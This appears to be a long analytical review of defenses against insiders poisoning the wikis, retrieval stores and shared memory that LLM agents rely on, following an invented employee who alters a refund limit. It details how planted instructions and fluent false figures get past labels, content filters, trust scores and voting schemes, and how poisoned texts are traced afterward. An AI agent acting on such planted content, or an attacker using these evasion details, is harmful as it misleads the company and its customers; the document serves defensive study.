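Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50.0% of tasks and the unprotected agent 84.3%. A better model recovers some of the loss; with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were by design, since many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A company worried about Dan wants to prevent this, but many offices have legitimate work that is done this way.

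The zero result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so every attack was labelled correctly. A company can't do the same, because it doesn't know in advance which page Dan will edit.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) finds a similar trade-off with stronger models. Its agents write their actions as programs in Haskell, whose type checker can reject a forbidden program before it runs. The policy lowers the model's privileges to those of the source it has just read. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5 each resisted all 105 attacks without any policy.

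Zhou and colleagues then simulated a better attack by forcing part of the agent to carry out the planted instructions. Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks succeeded without the policy, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. The policy also ruled out some legitimate actions and cut the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%. Since the models had already resisted the ordinary attacks, a company would accept this loss mainly to protect against attacks that nobody has published yet.

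### False values that pass the check

All these attacks used planted instructions. A planted falsehood can get past labels more easily. For example, the policies in the tested version of FIDES checked the source of the decision to call a tool but not the source of the values passed to it.

Suppose the clerk tells the agent to copy the cleaning company's account number from the wiki page into the finance record. This instruction counts as trusted because it came from the clerk. The agent stores Dan's number in a variable and passes it to the finance tool without showing it to the main model. Hiding the page protects the model from any commands written there, but also prevents it from detecting that the number looks odd.

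Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted values as well. That would block far more legitimate work, so later systems narrow the requirement. *Kairos* (2026) requires a trusted source only for values that control an action, such as a message's recipient or the command to run. For a payment, that includes the account number but not a comment in the supplier's file. *PerMIT* (2026) lets an untrusted value reach a sensitive action only if the user has authorized that exact value, so the clerk would have to confirm the specific account number.

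FIDES can reduce an untrusted page to a yes or no, and a policy may accept the result because a single bit is too small to hold an instruction. But the answer can still be false. If the question is whether Maria may refund 1,500 euros, Dan's page changes the answer from no to yes. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats this kind of manipulation as a separate threat from planted commands.

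### Who can raise an entry's level

Mixing data can lower its integrity level but never raise it. Biba warned that under one version of the low-water mark, careless use would reduce everything to the lowest level in the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the same difficulty in agents, where labels accumulate until they no longer distinguish anything. Someone therefore needs to be able to raise an entry's level, and an insider who wants to manipulate the agents will want that power.

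Prudentia, from the group behind FIDES, lets the user vouch for a piece of data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of an email listing ten tasks. The user can approve each of the ten resulting actions or endorse the email once. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced human interventions by up to about half compared with FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks without any human intervention.

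If the clerk endorses the whole supplier page to save time, Dan's number becomes trusted too. The tests could not detect this problem because they counted interventions when nobody was attacking and assumed that the user would approve.

Agent memory needs a rule too, since agents write new entries from old ones. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory gets the lowest authority of its sources, and only its owner can raise that authority. This works for a personal assistant, but if Dan owns a false entry in a shared memory, he can raise its authority himself. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires at least two independent parties, identified through separate login channels or separate administrative domains. Dan could not meet this requirement with a second account in his own department, but he could with an accomplice in another department.

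A company can start before it has labelled its whole wiki. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent use unlabelled sources, but treats them cautiously enough that adding the missing labels later can't turn an allowed action into a forbidden one.

Labels on whole conversations are crude, and researchers are trying to trace influence more precisely. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which follows data through paraphrases, decisions and stored memories. It detected these flows substantially better than FIDES on a benchmark of 400 scenarios. However, it works offline, so it can help explain a wrong payment but can't prevent one.

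### Splitting the permission to write

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends using labels alongside least privilege, the principle that each account gets only the permissions its job requires. Companies commonly apply this principle to reading. Applying it to writing would split the single permission that Dan's manager gave him, so that he could still correct procedures on the support wiki but could not set a figure that an agent acts on. Xu and colleagues also call for checks on what enters a store, because detecting injected prompts or aligning the model does not keep poisoned content out.

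With existing technology, an organization can give every person and agent an individual identity on each connection, unlike in the code database, where all the agents' tools shared one session. The database can then refuse changes from anyone whose job doesn't include maintaining it. This stops an employee who has write access only by accident, but not a legitimate maintainer or someone who has stolen a maintainer's password. A wiki already has individual accounts, so requiring them doesn't make it less open. Whoever connects the agents must do the extra work of setting up the agents' identities and recording which person prompted each change an agent makes.

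*Provable Authority* (2026) cites a related principle of modern network security, that nobody is trusted automatically because of where they connect from or because their earlier requests went well. Ahn and Chang's attack on shared memory exploited trust based on past success.

A company can also give agents read-only connections by default, as Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommended, though this stops only people who have to write through an agent. It also prevents agents from fixing a broken link or saving a useful lesson. The company could let them write to a separate drafts area that no agent may use for decisions, which Biba's rules would allow a program at a low integrity level to do.

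### Approved collections for important questions

The most useful way to divide sources may be by the type of question. Agents can use the whole wiki for everyday questions but take refund limits, bank details and safety rules only from a small approved collection. Building this restriction into the tool is safer than relying on the model to follow it. If the refund software reads the limit directly from the finance department's collection, Dan's page can't change what the agent pays, even if the model treats the page as accurate.

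*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such collections for agents. It gives people the role of viewer, editor or reviewer for a document, folder, tag or whole collection, and agents receive only versions that have been reviewed and published. In a test with 30 questions, agents using approved current versions gave acceptable answers 97% of the time, compared with 90% to 93% for agents using an ordinary keyword search that could also return outdated versions. The agents using approved versions also needed about a third as much input text.

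One of the researchers works for PromptOwl, a company whose name suggests a product in this area. The test concerned old versions rather than malicious ones. The system also computes a digital fingerprint of each version so that anyone can detect later tampering. If a reviewer approves Dan's false limit, the fingerprint will still match, because it only shows whether the text has changed since.

An approved collection prevents people who can edit only the open wiki from changing what agents rely on. The collection's own editors and reviewers remain a risk, and they become more attractive targets for bribery or password theft. Wiki administrators may also remain a risk because, as Biba pointed out, anyone able to change a folder can give themselves access to whatever is inside it. The collection therefore needs different administrators from the open wiki.

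The rest of the wiki stays open, but the company has to maintain two sets of pages. If finance raises the refund limit and nobody updates the approved page, the agent will quote the old figure even though the open page is correct. When the approved pages don't have an answer, the agent should ask a person instead of using the open wiki.

### Approval by a second person

Requiring a second person's approval stops a lone insider and a thief with one stolen account. It fails if two employees collude, if an outsider has stolen both passwords, or if the approver barely looks at the change. The last failure is probably the most common, judging by how often reviewers ignored changes to instruction files.

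The approval also has to cover exactly what takes effect. *Provable Authority* describes how hard it is to ensure that a person approves the transaction the computer will carry out, rather than whatever the screen displays. For example, an agent might ask a manager to approve "updated details for the cleaning company" without showing the account number. European payment rules address this problem by tying a customer's authentication code to a specific amount and payee, and *Provable Authority* extends the tie to every important field. The manager's approval would then be valid for only one account number.

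The same idea works for text. In *L3M* (2026), nobody can authorize a change they wrote, and each approval is tied to a fingerprint of the exact text that a person read. Any later edit cancels the approval, so Dan could not get a harmless page approved and then change one digit. A second model, without tools, also judges risky actions. It can catch an obviously strange request, but if it relies on Dan's page, it will probably reach the same conclusion as the first model.

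Approval is the most burdensome of these controls for an open wiki. Suppose staff make 1,000 edits a week and each review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours, and people would soon stop fixing small mistakes rather than wait for approval. If only 40 of those edits affect pages that agents act on, reviewing those takes two hours. These figures are invented, and none of these studies measured the actual burden, but the difference is a strong reason to require approval only for the approved collection.

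### Contractors and prolific writers

Access that expires on a fixed date locks out former contractors whose passwords would otherwise still work, as allegedly happened at Disney. It doesn't stop current staff or undo a contractor's earlier edits. Biba already doubted that lists of permitted users could protect data well where staff change quickly and share a lot of it. A company can partly address the earlier edits by having a second person review a departing contractor's recent changes, at least on pages that agents use in decisions. Expiry dates cause little trouble for an open wiki, mainly renewals and the occasional contractor who loses access halfway through a job.

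Limiting how many entries one author can add would make it much harder to plant thousands of texts, as POISONCRAFT does, and would weaken attacks like PoisonedRAG that work best with several texts. It wouldn't stop an insider who can edit the official refund page, because that takes only one change. An insider with several accounts could also get around the limit by spreading entries across them.

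The limit would mostly inconvenience honest people, such as a technical writer who documents a new product in a week. A company could apply it only to new entries on the same topic, or let a manager lift it for a particular project. Even a loose limit somewhat helps defences that compare several entries before answering, because it restricts how many of those entries one account can supply.

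## Why filters and trust scores miss insiders, and what voting can guarantee

Somebody has to be able to edit the refund page, so write controls cannot keep out every false entry. Automatic defences are meant to catch those that get through. Content filters check an entry's text, while trust scores also depend on who wrote it. Voting systems compare the answers produced from several entries, and some have a mathematical guarantee.

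### Fluent lies and altered numbers

Content filters look for odd wording, repetition, or text whose meaning is out of place in the store. Dan's sentence about a 2,000-euro limit is false, but it reads like any other sentence about refunds and has none of these signs.

Filters that compare embeddings are especially bad at detecting changed numbers. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, studied an insider who alters one figure in a government document. Changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left the passage's embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. An embedding mostly represents what a passage is about, and both versions are about the same deduction. Patil tested 174 such changes with two embedding models. A filter that flagged any shift above 0.05 caught none with either model. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 caught one with the first model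 and three with the second.

RAGShield extracts each figure from a document and compares it with other documents. In a test on US tax publications, it caught all 430 altered figures, while embedding filters missed 79% to 90% of them. But if only one wiki page gives the refund limit, RAGShield has nothing to compare it with. It also flags changes made outside the government's usual timetable for updating tax figures, but that check doesn't help with a refund limit that managers can change on any day.

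*SMSR* tested a simpler filter that combined a list of suspicious words, a measure of how unusual the text was, and a check for entries whose meaning was an outlier. False policy updates written to avoid the filter fooled the agent in all 15 test scenarios.

### Three checks that failed together

One defense is to combine several weak checks so that an attacker has to beat all of them. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses three. The first scores each document for repetitive wording and known signs of an attack, and blocks it if the score is 0.5 or above. The second ranks the retrieved documents by trust and drops those with low scores. In the third, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 each answer from the remaining documents, and the system accepts an answer that at least two of them give.

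The test used the original PoisonedRAG texts, five for each of 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The three checks cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. Almost all of this drop came from one rule in the first check. Each planted text scored exactly 0.5 because it began with a copy of the question.

They then removed the copied question, gave each document an ordinary title and changed nothing else. All 500 planted documents passed the first check. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with all three checks and 56% of the time with no defence. On HotpotQA the rates were 85% and 86%.

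Mohanty and colleagues write that the change had no downside for the attacker, but on Natural Questions it lowered the success rate without any defence from 79% to 56%, presumably because a text without the question matches the question less well. So even a crude filter can push an outsider towards a weaker attack. Dan avoids this problem because he edits a page that the assistant already retrieves.

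The second check would actively protect him. Its trust score is

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

where consistency measures how many words a document shares with the others retrieved. The system drops documents that score below 0.35. A document from an approved source has a provenance score of 1, so its trust is at least 0.45 and the system can never drop it. The researchers present this as a guarantee for honest documents, but it applies equally to a false figure on an approved page. In their own tests, the planted documents carried a label identifying them as poisoned, which lowered their provenance score to 0.1. The defence failed even with this help, which no real company would have.

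To test the third check, the researchers fixed the number of planted texts among the five that the models read.

| Planted texts | Attack success (%) | Agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99 | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when every document was false. They come from three different companies, but they all read the same documents, so their mistakes are not independent. On several questions Claude gave the right answer or pointed out a contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it. When the models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted documents and asked them again. Even when no texts had been planted, this step discarded a legitimate document on 11 of the 100 questions.

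### A risk score that insiders cannot reach

Roy and Basu (2026), in *MemSentry*, judge a memory by its writer as well as its text. Before an agent saves a proposed memory, MemSentry accepts it, sends it to a person for review, or quarantines it. In simplified notation, its risk score is

R = 0.25(1 − T) + 0.30S + 0.20A + 0.15D + 0.10C

T is the trust in the source, from 0 to 1. S is a classifier's estimate of the text's risk. A is the share of the affected systems that the writer has no permission for, weighted by their importance. D is the projected harm to the company's security, and C is the share of all its systems that the memory affects. MemSentry quarantines anything that scores 0.70 or more.

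An employee who has logged in normally has a trust T of 1, so the first term is zero. Projected harm, D, is also multiplied by (1 − T), so it is zero too. The remaining terms add up to at most 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60, which is too low to trigger quarantine, however dangerous the content a verified employee writes.

Dan's false limit would score far less than that. He has permission to edit the refund page, so A is zero. MemSentry's rule-based classifier gives an "operational fact" a risk of 0.10. If the page affects one system out of 20, the score is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.035. MemSentry accepts scores up to 0.30 when the text looks harmless and the system is not critical, so it would save the false limit without anyone's approval.

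MemSentry relies on human review to catch more obviously dangerous entries from insiders. Roy and Basu tested this by replaying 1,000 scenarios as if a verified insider had written each one, varying how many systems the insider had permission for. MemSentry never quarantined an entry automatically. When the insider had no permissions, it sent every entry to review, including the harmless ones. When the insider had full permissions, the result depended almost entirely on the classifier.

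| Classifier | Share of entries needing review that a person would see (%) |
|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings with logistic regression | 91 |
| Word frequencies with a support vector machine | 67 |
| Fixed text patterns | 13 |
| Fine-tuned sentence embeddings (SetFit) | 3 |

The best and worst of these start from the same embedding model, so a company could easily choose the wrong one. The 91% may also be too high, because the replay included the 700 scenarios used to train the classifier. In a separate test on the other 300, the classifier sent 72% of such entries to a person.

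A smaller test used ten pairs of requests with nearly identical wording. In one pair, an engineer asks to keep a server's new importance rating, with the owner's approval attached in one version and missing in the other. None of the four classifiers got more than three pairs right. The classifier that scored 91% sent 19 of the 20 requests to a person, and SetFit accepted 19. Two of the requests were attacks that MemSentry should have quarantined, but two of the classifiers led it to accept both. This contradicts the paper's statement that all dangerous insider content goes to review.

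All the evidence is synthetic. GPT-4 wrote the 1,000 scenarios, and the company was a randomly generated network of 20 systems. The attacks involved things like hiding security alerts and storing passwords, so we can learn little from them about false business figures. MemSentry caught every attack from outside, but only because a separate rule quarantines anything from an unverified outsider, whatever it contains, and that rule would also block an honest customer's email.

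Trust could instead depend on a writer's past behaviour. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), an agent that wrote normally for a while and then began adding contradictory content lost 72% of its trust score. This should help against a long campaign, but Dan needs only one edit, and the system can't lower his score until it recognizes that edit as bad.

### Answering from each passage separately

Voting systems do not have to decide whether any particular entry is honest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, the best-known voting system for document search, which is designed to withstand a small number of bad passages whatever they contain.

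In an ordinary prompt, one bad passage can influence the whole answer. RobustRAG has the model answer the question once from each passage alone and then combines the answers, so a bad passage can corrupt only one of them. The models in TriShieldRAG lacked this separation.

For multiple-choice questions, the software combines the answers by a simple vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and the attacker controls one. If the leading answer among the nine honest passages is ahead by more than one vote, the tenth cannot change the result. With *k′* bad passages, the lead has to exceed *k′*. This holds whatever text the attacker writes.

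Open-ended questions are harder to vote on because models can phrase the same answer in many ways. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each reply, counts how many replies contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. A second version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next word.

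With RobustRAG, two small open models were guaranteed to answer 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions correctly when one passage in ten was bad. With no attack, they answered 78% to 81% of the multiple-choice questions and 53% to 71% of the short-answer questions correctly. When Xiang and colleagues ran real attacks, at most 15% succeeded against RobustRAG, compared with up to 100% against an ordinary system. The guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were bad. RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

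These tests used Google results, where many pages answer the same question. On a company wiki, only one page may give the refund limit. RobustRAG ignores replies of "I don't know" and, for short answers, keeps a keyword if it appears in at least min(0.2*n*, 3) of the remaining *n* replies. If Dan's page is the only one with an answer, *n* is 1 and the threshold is 0.2, so RobustRAG keeps his figure. It discards a keyword that appears in a single reply only when *n* is at least 6.

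This is a limit of the problem as well as the method. The researchers note that without reliable outside knowledge, even a person could not answer correctly unless useful honest passages outnumbered malicious ones. Newer methods also assume that bad passages are a minority. *PRA-RAG* (2026), for example, draws random groups of three from eight retrieved texts, and its default test poisons one of the eight.

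### Signatures and random samples

SMSR applies voting to agent memory, where ordinary conversations keep adding new entries. The first of its two parts is a signature. When an entry arrives through the normal route, the server combines its text, session number and time with a secret key to produce a code. The agent ignores any entry without a valid code. This cut the success rate of attacks by someone writing directly into the database from between 93% and 100% to zero.

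Signing doesn't stop Dan, whose entry arrives through the normal route and gets a valid signature. When signatures were the only defense, the attack still succeeded 93% to 100% of the time for authenticated writers like him.

The second part of SMSR is meant to counter the insider. It retrieves 20 candidate entries instead of the usual five. It draws five of them at random, has the agent answer from those, and repeats this until it has five answers. A judge, which is another language model call, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. SMSR returns an answer with the most common label.

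The guarantee comes from counting how often the poisoned entry gets drawn. If one of the 20 candidates is poisoned, the chance that a draw of five leaves it out is

(19 choose 5) / (20 choose 5) = 15/20 = 0.75

so 25% of draws include it. The proof makes the worst assumption, that the agent gives the attacker's answer every time it sees the poisoned entry. A malicious majority then needs at least three of the five draws to include that entry:

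10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ = 0.088 + 0.015 + 0.001 = 0.104

With *t* poisoned entries among the candidates, the chance of a clean draw becomes (20 − *t* choose 5) / (20 choose 5), and the rest of the calculation is the same.

| Poisoned entries among 20 | Draws that include at least one (%) | Upper limit on attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 44.7 | 40.2 |
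| 3 | 60.1 | 68.4 |

The protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned entries grows, because with three, most draws contain at least one. MIMPA, the attack on shared memory, planted its note in up to three records. A company could retrieve more candidates, but to keep the limit below 10% it would need 39 with two poisoned entries and 57 with three. SMSR therefore depends on another control, such as a cap on entries per author, to keep the number of poisoned entries small.

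### How the bound held up

The experiments used 15 policy questions about a fictional company, such as how much an employee may spend without the finance chief's approval. With 20 honest memories and one poisoned one, the attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 10.9%), which is close to but below the limit of 10.4%. This is roughly the rate expected if the agent gave the false answer nine times out of ten when it saw the poisoned entry.

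In a more realistic test, the attacker only chatted with the agent, which then saved the false claim itself. SMSR cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3% in 150 trials.

In a store of only ten honest memories, the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time with one poisoned entry, 80.0% with two and 92.7% with three. The paper calls its 20-memory store "production-scale", which overstates its size, and the experiments on that store did not include two or three poisoned entries. The defence needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

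The proof assumes that a malicious answer needs three of the five votes, but the published procedure picks the most common of three labels. Two malicious answers can therefore tie with two correct ones if the fifth is "neither". If every such tie went to the attacker, the worst case for one poisoned entry would be the chance that at least two draws include it, which is 36.7%. The paper suggests seven draws to tighten the limit to 7.1%, but then three malicious answers could win outright against two correct and two "neither". A company can fix this by requiring more than half of the votes for any answer and telling the user when no answer reaches that threshold.

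### What the impossibility theorem proves

SMSR also includes a theorem about content filters that judge an entry only by its text and the question, and that always give the same verdict on the same input. According to the theorem, an attacker can always find a malicious entry that such a filter accepts.

The claim is false as stated. A filter that rejects everything meets the definition and accepts no malicious entry, and so does a filter that accepts only exact copies of approved texts. The proof covers only filters that accept any text that is fluent and relevant enough, and it describes how to write a false text that qualifies.

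A narrower version of the argument is sound. If a filter must accept honest policy updates it has never seen before, and has no other information about whether they are true, it cannot reliably keep out false updates written in the same style, because a sentence such as "The limit rose to 2,000 euros in June" reads the same whether or not the limit rose.

The paper's own sampling bound depends only on how many candidates are poisoned, regardless of who wrote them, so its conclusion that a system needs to record provenance at the time of writing doesn't follow either. Signatures are still useful because they force attackers to use a route where the company can limit and record what each person adds.

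### A judge that already knows the answer

The judge has to tell a malicious answer from a correct one. In the experiments, each scenario specified both answers. The company was fictional, so a model could hardly have known which answers about its policies were correct or malicious without being told. Two judge models agreed on 97.6% of 84 replies, but this shows only that they applied the labels consistently.

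A real company doesn't have such a list. If someone had given the judge the correct refund limit, the agent could use that figure and skip the vote. Otherwise, the judge would have no basis for flagging "2,000 euros" as malicious.

SMSR can't replace the judge with a count of identical replies. In one run of the 15 scenarios, counting identical replies let the attack succeed 93.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% when the judge's labels decided the same vote. The poisoned replies all repeated one specific claim, while the honest ones said "I don't know" in different words, so the false claim was often the most common text even when most replies were honest.

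A judge could instead group replies that mean the same thing, without deciding which are true. The system would then need a rule for counting "I don't know". Suppose that only Dan's page, out of 20 candidates, gives a refund limit. If "I don't know" counts as a vote, his figure loses about 90% of the time, but so would a correct figure that appeared on only one page. If "I don't know" doesn't count, his figure wins whenever at least one of the five draws includes his page, which has a probability of 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Under either rule, voting can't distinguish a false entry from a true one when no other entry supports it. SMSR still answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, so most of those answers probably had support from several entries.

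The paper also tested a rival method based on A-MemGuard, an earlier defence for agent memory. It compares the agent's answer with the model's answer without memory, and uses the second if they differ. Against this method, the attack succeeded only 3.8% of the time. But a model without memory has no access to a private refund policy, so the method would probably reject the true limit as well. The comparison includes no accuracy figure to show whether it does.

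Kwon concludes from the tests of memory software that an agent should not decide anything important based on a single memory. An agent with only one page on refund limits would therefore need to find a second source or ask a person.

### Counting authors instead of entries

SMSR counts entries, so three entries from Dan get three chances to be drawn. Suppose the software instead grouped the candidates by author and drew five out of 20 authors for each vote. Dan's three entries would then count as one poisoned source, and the upper limit on his chance of success would fall from 68.4% to 10.4%. He would need an accomplice or a second account to raise it again.

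Counting authors would also deal with rewording, which defeats filters for duplicate text. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) describes sets of six passages that support the same false answer in different words. On average, two passages in a set have a word overlap of only 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they look like independent evidence. If one account wrote all six, the author count would still be one.

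The arithmetic is less helpful in practice, because few topics on a company wiki have 20 authors. It is also unclear who counts as the author of a page with thirty editors, or of a memory that the agent wrote after talking to Dan. Colleagues may also repeat his claim in good faith, and each would add a vote, so the system needs to count independent sources.

None of these studies tested a vote by human author against an insider. The closest experiments involve AI agents that share a memory and repeat one another's claims.

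*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) compares rules for deciding which claims to save. On synthetic data, 59.7% of the memories saved by a rule that counted repetitions should not have been saved. A rule that counted distinct sources did slightly worse, at 62.5%, and missed half of the valid memories. On 120 claims from real agent records, counting sources lowered the share slightly, from 44.2% to 40.0%.

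Counting sources did so little because two sources can have the same origin, such as a shared prompt or an earlier note that both agents read. When Qi and colleagues accounted for these connections, the share of bad memories fell to 4.0% on the synthetic data and 3.2% on the real claims, but people had to review 69% of the real claims. A much simpler rule, which sent every claim with connected sources to review, reduced the share of bad memories to 3.3% and required people to review 49% of the claims.

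In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of six agents through invented scenarios, using four models. One group of rules merged near-copies, then saved a claim only if at least two independent sources supported it. These rules let in 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones. True claims often have just one source, and a false claim can appear to have two if somebody copies and rewords it.

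The most useful rule in that study saved claims from sources labelled authoritative if nothing contradicted them, regardless of how many sources made them. It let in 12% to 16% of false claims and 13% to 48% of true ones, and an agent that answered from the memory repeated a false claim in only 6% to 9% of tests. But Li and colleagues found that the rule also accepted reworded falsehoods that carried the authoritative label. Dan's edit would get that label if he could change the official refund page. Once an uncontradicted false claim was in the shared memory, the agent repeated it 97% to 99% of the time.

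## Auditing edits, tracing bad answers and repairing the store

Some false entries will get past every write control and filter, so a company also needs a way to find out which entry caused a bad answer, who wrote it and what else it affected. Research on this is thin. The survey by Xu and colleagues puts provenance and repair in the same neglected category as protecting the store itself.

### Records that link an answer to an edit

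Suppose the finance department notices on June 20 that the refund agent paid a customer 1,900 euros without a manager's approval. The limit for refunds without approval is 200 euros and is listed on the refund page. An investigator has to work backwards from the payment and needs a separate record for each step.

| Record | What it contains in this invented case |
|---|---|
| Resulting action | A refund of 1,900 euros at 10:42 on June 12, with an ID for the agent's run |
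| Answer | A statement that the refund is within the 2,000-euro limit |
| Prompt | Everything the model read, including a passage from the refund page |
| Retrieved entries | Five passages, each with its page and version number |
| Index time | Version 48 of the refund page entered the index at 9:15 on June 3 |
| Entry version | Version 48 changed 200 to 2,000, and version 49 changed it back on June 13 |
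| Acting agent | None, because someone edited the page in a browser |
| Author | Dan's account, with the time and device of the login |

Ordinary logs record the edits and the answer, but not which version of the page the assistant read. The wiki's history contains versions 48 and 49 and Dan's name. The chat log contains the question and the answer, perhaps with a link to the refund page. By June 20 that link opens version 49, which gives the correct limit, so the model appears to have made up the figure.

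An investigator could guess which edit led to a bad answer by comparing the times of the edits and the answer. This is weak evidence if the index takes minutes or a day to pick up an edit, or if the answer drew on several pages. The retrieval record therefore has to include the exact version of each page retrieved, and the store has to keep those versions.

Cui and Liu's *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a log that fills most of this gap. For each answer, their software saves the list of retrieved passages, which of them went into the prompt and in what position, the full prompt, and the answer. A company would still have to connect this log to the wiki's history and to the agent's actions.

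For agent memory, the log also has to record why the system accepted an entry. MemSentry, Roy and Basu's memory filter, saves its trust and risk scores, its decision and its reasons for each proposed memory. It explains its decisions with fixed templates instead of a language model, so the same input and settings always produce the same record. The record doesn't show which later answers used the memory.

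Anyone who can edit the logs can break the chain, so the company should keep the logs in an append-only system run by different administrators from the wiki's.

### Finding the pages behind a wrong answer

The prompt shows what the model read, but five passages in a prompt are only five suspects. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAGForensics to narrow them down. It starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

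1. It retrieves the five texts that best match the question.
2. It asks a language model whether each text tries to induce the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true.
3. It removes the texts that the model flags and retrieves again, until it has found five that the model considers harmless.

The researchers tested it on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, using 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on each dataset. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly, flagging at most 2.7% of honest texts and missing at most 3.2% of planted ones. Performance stayed steady as they raised the number of planted texts per question from 5 to 40, but those tests did not cover a case like Dan's, with only one edited page.

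RAGForensics looks for texts that support the wrong answer, whatever their writers intended. If a colleague copied Dan's figure into a training guide in good faith, the method should flag the guide too. That is useful for repair, but a flag doesn't show that whoever wrote the text meant harm.

A wrong answer may also come from the model itself. To check, the researchers remove the flagged texts and ask the question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, they conclude that no attack caused it.

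*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, later tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts, apparently because instructions in those texts also misled the model doing the checking. Across five datasets, the attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after the researchers removed everything RAGForensics had flagged.

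Their replacement, RAGOrigin, takes the texts in order of similarity to the question, in groups of five, and has a model answer from each group instead of judging each text. It stops once half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores every text it has examined on three measures: how similar the text is to the question, how well a small model can predict the question from the text, and how well that model can predict the wrong answer. It puts these scores on a common scale, averages them, splits the texts into high and low scorers, and treats the high scorers as poisoned.

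In the main tests, which covered nine attacks and five datasets, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of honest texts and missed less than 1% of planted ones. Removing the flagged texts cut the success rate of every attack to 1% or less. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors and cost a small fraction of a cent.

Zhang and colleagues also had the attacker delete every text that contained the right answer, as a malicious administrator could. RAGOrigin still missed at most 2% of the planted texts. Adding ten relevant texts per question after the wrong answer also made little difference. They did not test an attacker who removes the lie before anyone investigates, as Dan did on June 13. A search of the current wiki can't find version 48, so the investigator would have to run the trace on the saved prompt or on a restored copy of the store.

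Another limitation of RAGOrigin is that splitting texts into two groups always produces a high-scoring group, even if nobody planted anything. The investigator therefore needs to do the same check of removing the suspected texts and asking the question again.

### Tracing an answer to particular words

Deleting a page because of one false figure would also remove the correct procedures around it. RAGCharacter, the system that Cui and Liu built on their log, looks for the words responsible for a wrong answer. It first searches the prompt for the wrong answer, hides those words and runs the model again. If the wrong answer persists, it hides up to five passages one at a time to see which matters most. It then repeats the process with sentences and phrases inside that passage, and shortens the selection as far as it can.

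The tests used five attacks and six models. Cui and Liu measured how closely the selected characters matched the planted ones with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls if the software selects too much or too little. Average scores were 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO. The researchers also adapted RAGForensics and RAGOrigin to select words, and these versions scored 0.36 to 0.82 on Natural Questions with four of the models.

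These scores cover only answers that matched a planted falsehood. GPT-5-mini declined to answer at least 88% of the time, so it supplied few cases. The software also made the scored selection largely by searching for the exact words of the wrong answer. That would work well if the assistant told Maria "2,000 euros". But if an agent approved a refund of 1,900 euros, its output might not contain the false limit, and the software would have to rely on the slower method of hiding text.

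### When several entries share responsibility

Hiding or removing one entry at a time can clear two guilty entries. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, use this kind of test on agent memory. In simplified notation, the influence of a memory *m* is

influence(*m*) = harm(original answer) − harm(answer without *m*)

where harm is 1 for the attacker's answer and 0 for any other. Suppose two memories each give the limit as 2,000 euros. Removing either one leaves the other, the agent still gives the false limit, and both get an influence of 1 − 1 = 0. If the lie works only when both are present, removing either one stops it, and both get a score of 1.

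RAGCharacter partly solves the problem of duplicates by searching for suspicious words in up to three rounds, keeping the ones it has already found hidden. An investigator could also remove entries in pairs. Testing every pair takes 10 runs for 5 entries but 190 for 20, and the method still fails if there are three copies of the same lie.

RAGOrigin scores each text separately, so duplicates don't hide one another. It also missed at most 2% of the texts in an attack that needs two texts to work together. But each of those texts, unlike Dan's page, began with a copy of the target question, which raises two of RAGOrigin's three scores regardless of how the text affects the answer.

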